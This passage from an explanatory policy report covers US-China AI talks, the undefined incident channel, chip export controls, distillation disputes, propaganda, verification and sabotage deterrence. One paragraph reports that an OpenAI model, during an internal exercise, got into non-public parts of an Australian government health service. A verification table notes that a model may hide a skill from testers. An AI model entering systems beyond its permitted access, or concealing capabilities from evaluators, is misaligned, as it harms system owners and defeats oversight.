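National rivalry may also increase government testing. Although the AI Action Plan called for removing rules, it also called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. In 2026 a federal bill known as GAAIA proposed giving CAISI $100 million a year and requiring frontier developers to hire licensed auditors. According to Transformer, the auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were good enough, not just whether it had followed them.

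### Competition, money, politics or changed beliefs?

A company may weaken a safety promise because it fears a rival, wants more revenue, fears the government or has concluded that the danger is smaller than it thought, and each of these causes leaves different evidence.

The least convincing explanation for Anthropic's decision is that the company came to believe its models were less risky. It wrote that it could no longer make a strong argument that biological risks were low, though it could not show they were high either. It did not report that its models had turned out to be safe, and this evidence alone would have given it no reason to become less cautious.

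Money is harder to rule out as a motive. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public in November, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and a binding promise to stop work could have worried investors. Even a monopoly would face that pressure from investors. But a company interested only in revenue would not have held back Mythos or refused Chinese customers.

Anthropic also named an "anti-regulatory political climate" as a reason for the new policy. Its dispute with the Pentagon came to a head the same week, and AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* covered the two events together. But the dispute was about how the military could use Anthropic's models, while the pause was about when Anthropic would build them, so the timing alone is weak evidence that one event caused the other.

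Comparing companies gives slightly better evidence. All three companies that failed the Future of Life Institute's index were behind the leading American developers. Race models predict this, because a weaker team can win only by skimping on safety. But weaker companies also usually have less money for safety staff, so they might score badly even with no chance of catching up.

To judge how much competition has shaped government decisions, it helps to ask whether officials would have wanted the same policies without China. Many of the politicians and investors who now cite the race have long opposed regulating business, so competition with China may have given them a better argument without changing their aims. The June withdrawal is different, because the administration acted against a leading American company and delayed its products, which an official who cared only about winning would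 have been reluctant to do.

Anthropic's policy may provide the best test of whether competition explains the change it made in February. The company has promised to delay its most powerful models if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have stronger safeguards than it does. If either happened and Anthropic kept its promise, its explanation would become much more believable, but if it found a new reason to continue, competition would look more like an excuse.

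## Can rival states agree on limits, and would limits cover propaganda?

A company that won't slow down alone might do so if governments required its rivals to slow down too. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither has announced a binding limit, and the AI terms they have announced do not mention propaganda.

### What they agreed in September

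The talks began as part of trade negotiations. Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the first session in New York, according to 央视新闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report from China's state broadcaster. It was the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), but Biden administration officials had already discussed AI with Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

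Xi visited Washington a few days after the New York session, and both governments then announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) uses that term, but China's announcement, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026), still uses "AI".

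According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though the United States and China also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they agreed to tell each other immediately about any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. The AI channel has no such rule. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had explained what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning.

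A case from June 2026 shows why the definition matters. During an internal exercise at OpenAI, a model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. American officials might consider this a minor matter between a company and Australia, while Chinese officials might want to know at once that an American model had entered a foreign government's system.

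*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out aims for the November AI talks between China and the United States. The two countries would define "major risk" and decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what to do if one side failed to report.

### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

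The next day Bessent described a second understanding, on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. In the same interview he said that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", a much weaker limit under which an AI system could choose and attack a single target without human approval.

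The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither point. It reports only that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |
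| Guardrails | At least "minimum" ones, undefined | Not mentioned |
| Military decisions | Humans always involved, at least in major ones | Not mentioned |
| Human control of AI in general | Human judgment "firmly in command" | AI always under human control |

Xi may have agreed to more than his government published, but an understanding that only one side describes is hard to rely on. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how it would work. None of it is legally binding, because fact sheets, meeting summaries and television interviews do not create enforceable duties.

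It is also unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. On 8 October, a Chinese spokesperson would not give a date and referred the question to the department in charge, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. By 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for a separate exchange. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may count the presidents' conversation there as the exchange. That conversation did not publicly settle any of the questions about incidents.

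### Two views of global rules

Trump and Xi disagree about who should make rules for AI. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had written in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

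China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, a position its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In November, a journalist asked another spokesperson, Mao Ning, about an AI supply chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries. She objected to ideological lines and "closed and exclusive" groups in AI, according to 曾's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

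China has something to gain from negotiating limits through the UN. Asia Times (2026) reported that it had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, each with the same vote in the General Assembly as the United States. The United States has the strongest AI companies and more to lose from limits. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

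### Keeping chips from China

While it talks to China about shared risks, the United States also tries to deny it the chips needed to train and run the best models. The rules of October 2022 scored a chip as

score = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

and restricted it if it scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The H800, which DeepSeek used, had about the same score but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second, which made it legal to sell. A year later the United States dropped the data condition, and the H800 became restricted too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400.

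Washington has since begun licensing sales of the H200, whose score is more than three times the 2022 limit. But on 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened the controls again, including on data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power.

The argument that denying chips to a rival gains time depends on how much computing power frontier AI needs. A company with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and serve fewer users, however good its engineers are. Bessent said China was probably "many years behind" in chips.

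The argument against export controls is that they give China a reason to end its reliance on American chips. Asia Times describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that more restrictions will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Bessent himself reported few Chinese orders for the H200, because China is trying to build its own supply. China has also limited imports of the chip, so the small number of orders does not show that its companies have enough computing power.

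Both arguments may be right, the first in the near term and the second later, as the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan believes. If so, the controls are most useful for bargaining now, because the United States will have less to offer or withhold as Chinese chips improve. Tightening them just before a summit may increase American leverage, but it also supports Beijing's claim that America wants to contain China.

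### The dispute over distillation

Chip controls do not stop a company from distilling a rival's model, which means training its own model on the rival model's answers. The company can copy some of the rival model's skills this way without repeating all the work that produced them.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of making more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Kratsios later accused Chinese entities in a White House memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The Next Web reported that three US security agencies named six Chinese companies in September.

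Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters, and American companies do use it too. CTGT, for example, trained its uncensored model on DeepSeek's answers. The disagreement is about permission, because OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competitors, while DeepSeek publishes its models for others to adapt.

A ban on distillation would be difficult to enforce, because each question can look like one from an ordinary customer. Companies can look for suspicious patterns across accounts, but tighter limits on access also shut out more honest customers. Distillation also weakens the case that chip controls slow competitors down, since every improvement to a public American model gives them something new to copy.

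### Why propaganda is harder to negotiate

Both countries would suffer if an AI system escaped control or started a war by mistake. Propaganda is different because each government wants to stop the other's without giving up its own freedom to speak or censor.

China treats rules about content as its own affair. It would be unlikely to let foreigners question its ban on chatbot answers that "undermine national unity", for example. In the United States, the First Amendment would make it very difficult for a president to promise that American newspapers or chatbots would stop criticising the Communist Party.

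The two governments also use the same words for different things. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". In Xinhua's English account, Xi warns of AI's "safety risks", while EconoTimes translates the same appeal using "security risks". Chinese officials also use the term for political security, meaning the protection of the Party's rule, which is why a national standard on the *anquan* of chatbots starts with subversion and national unity. China's AI Safety Governance Framework of 2024 also lists "cognitive warfare" as a risk.

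One side could take an agreement on "AI safety" to mean preventing accidents, while the other takes it to mean suppressing dissent. If an American chatbot gave Chinese users an accurate account of the Tiananmen massacre, Beijing could call that a security incident.

Influence campaigns are also deniable, and a ban would require the Chinese and American governments to give up something they do not readily admit to doing. GoLaxy says it has no affiliation with any government agency, and a private company probably ran the campaign against American data centres. The United States has also used covert propaganda. Reuters reported in 2024 that the American military had secretly run fake accounts during the pandemic to discredit Chinese vaccines in the Philippines.

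Rival states can agree to limit even acts they can deny. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain, although China denied having done so. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions around that time, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the deal. Washington had threatened sanctions, and the agreement covered an act that was much narrower than propaganda and that investigators could often trace.

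### Do the texts support this?

The 2026 agreements do not mention propaganda, but this is weak evidence that the two governments deliberately left it out, because the September announcements do not name any particular danger, not even biological weapons or hacking. The closest reference to propaganda in the surrounding material is a warning in the Chinese state media article on the November talks that deepfakes could damage trust in society.

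In 2023 the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which lists disinformation among the risks that frontier AI may amplify. A 2024 General Assembly resolution on AI, which the United States proposed and China co-sponsored, warned of harm to "information integrity". These texts show that rival states can agree that false information is a problem, at least when the agreement does not require them to act on it.

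Rival states disagree when a text becomes more specific. In 2011 China, Russia and two other countries proposed a UN code of conduct under which states would help curb information that undermined other countries' political and social stability. Western governments objected that this could justify censorship. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 similarly opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs. Its wording is broad enough to cover accurate foreign reporting.

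The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the one major treaty that bans a kind of propaganda, has not committed the United States and China to a shared limit. It requires states to prohibit "propaganda for war", but the United States ratified it while refusing to accept any restriction on free speech under that provision, and China has signed but never ratified it.

### What could anyone check?

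An agreement is more useful if each side can check whether the other is keeping it, and limits on computing power are the easiest to check. A data center with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 115,000 American homes, so satellite images and electricity records could help to find it.

Inspectors could then check what the chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips save occasional snapshots of the model in training. The developer would keep a record of its training, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the results matched the snapshots. They would not have to examine every chip. If a share f of the chips had done forbidden work and left evidence, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n would be

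1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips had been used to break the rules, inspectors who checked a sample of 300 would catch the violation about 95% of the time. Sampling fails if a country hides a whole data centre, because inspectors cannot check chips they do not know about. Better training methods could also let a developer build a dangerous model with too few chips to fall under the agreement.

Chip controls also affect this kind of checking. American lawmakers have proposed requiring exported chips to report their location, which would help to stop smuggling and could support a future agreement. But China may see such a feature as spying. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in the H20 chip. And if China comes to rely on its own chips, the United States will learn less from its export rules about how many chips China has.

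| What an agreement might limit | What someone could check | Who could do it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Chips, electricity use, training records | Inspectors, with help from satellites | Hidden sites and more efficient training |
| Models | Dangerous skills, resistance to misuse | Government testers or an agreed third party | A model may hide a skill, or its owner may change it later |
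| Chatbot answers | Replies to the same questions in several languages | Almost anyone with access | No agreed neutral point |
| Influence campaigns | Linked accounts, payments, copied text | Platforms, AI companies, intelligence agencies | Secret evidence and sponsors who deny involvement |

CAISI can download many Chinese models and test them without asking, but Chinese testers cannot do the same with closed American models, and Anthropic refuses to sell to companies based in China. An exchange of test methods, which Bessent said he expected, would let each government test its own models in a similar way, but each would still have to trust the other's results.

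Researchers can show that a chatbot defends Beijing more often in Chinese than in English, but they can't show that this breaks an agreement on propaganda unless both governments accept the same standard for a fair answer. A narrower rule, such as a ban on governments running fake accounts, wouldn't require anyone to judge opinions. But investigators would still have to prove who ran the accounts, and companies from one of the rival states would hold much of the evidence.

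### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think threats could limit the race without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, a rival would sabotage its project, first by hacking and, if that failed, perhaps by attacking its data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected sabotage. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because they expect retaliation.

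The main objection is that nobody knows where the line is. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a state would have to decide on sabotage while a rival's project was still unfinished and largely secret. A state would have reason to attack if

p × q × L > W

where p is the chance it gives the project of producing lasting dominance, q is the chance that sabotage works, L is the loss it would suffer under that dominance, and W is the expected cost of the conflict that sabotage might start. Suppose that L is 100, W is 20 and q is one half. The state would attack once p passed 40%. Its rival cannot see that estimate, so it might cross the line while believing it was well short of it.

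Fear of propaganda lowers the threshold for attack. If a government believed that a rival's dominance would also mean permanent control over what its people read, and this raised L to 200, it would attack once p passed 20%.

RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr similarly object in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that MAIM could encourage the preventive attacks it is meant to avoid. MAIM's supporters answer that states already have reasons to sabotage each other's projects, and that clearer warnings and better intelligence would make misjudgements less likely. That is a good argument for communication, but it makes deterrence depend on much of the same information as an agreement. MAIM would also do little about propaganda, since governments are unlikely to bomb a data centre to stop a biased chatbot.

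### Measures that need no treaty

The easiest step would be to create a standard reporting form for the incident channel. Each report could state what the model did, whether it reached systems outside the company, whether it was still running and what its operators had done to stop it. Either government could start using the form on its own. EconoTimes reported that Chan said cooperation might begin with sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he warned that distrust could hinder progress.

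The same channel could help with one dangerous kind of propaganda. If a fake video appeared to show Xi ordering an attack on Taiwan, or an American general announcing a strike, each government would want to know quickly whether it was real. They could agree to answer such questions without agreeing on what their citizens may read. But the channel would fail if one side refused to answer, as China's defence minister did when he declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

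Fraud is another possible starting point. According to Xinhua, Xi said in Shenzhen that cooperation against telephone and online fraud had produced good results and could go further. Criminals, like propagandists, use cloned voices and invented people, but neither government has to defend the criminals' right to speak. If the two countries' police learned to trace these fakes together, they would also build skills for investigating influence campaigns, though neither side would be likely to share evidence about its own campaigns.

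Joint attribution, in which several investigators publicly identify who is behind a campaign, is more realistic among allies. AI companies can see what an operator asked a model to write, social media platforms can see where it was posted, and governments may know who paid. Publishing this evidence together would make a denial less believable and reduce the suspicion that one company or government was serving its own interests. The United States made this harder for itself in 2025, when the Trump administration closed the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and the State Department office that tracked foreign disinformation. The administration argued that the State Department office had helped to censor Americans. Companies and independent researchers can still publish what they find, but they cannot replace the intelligence those offices could draw on.
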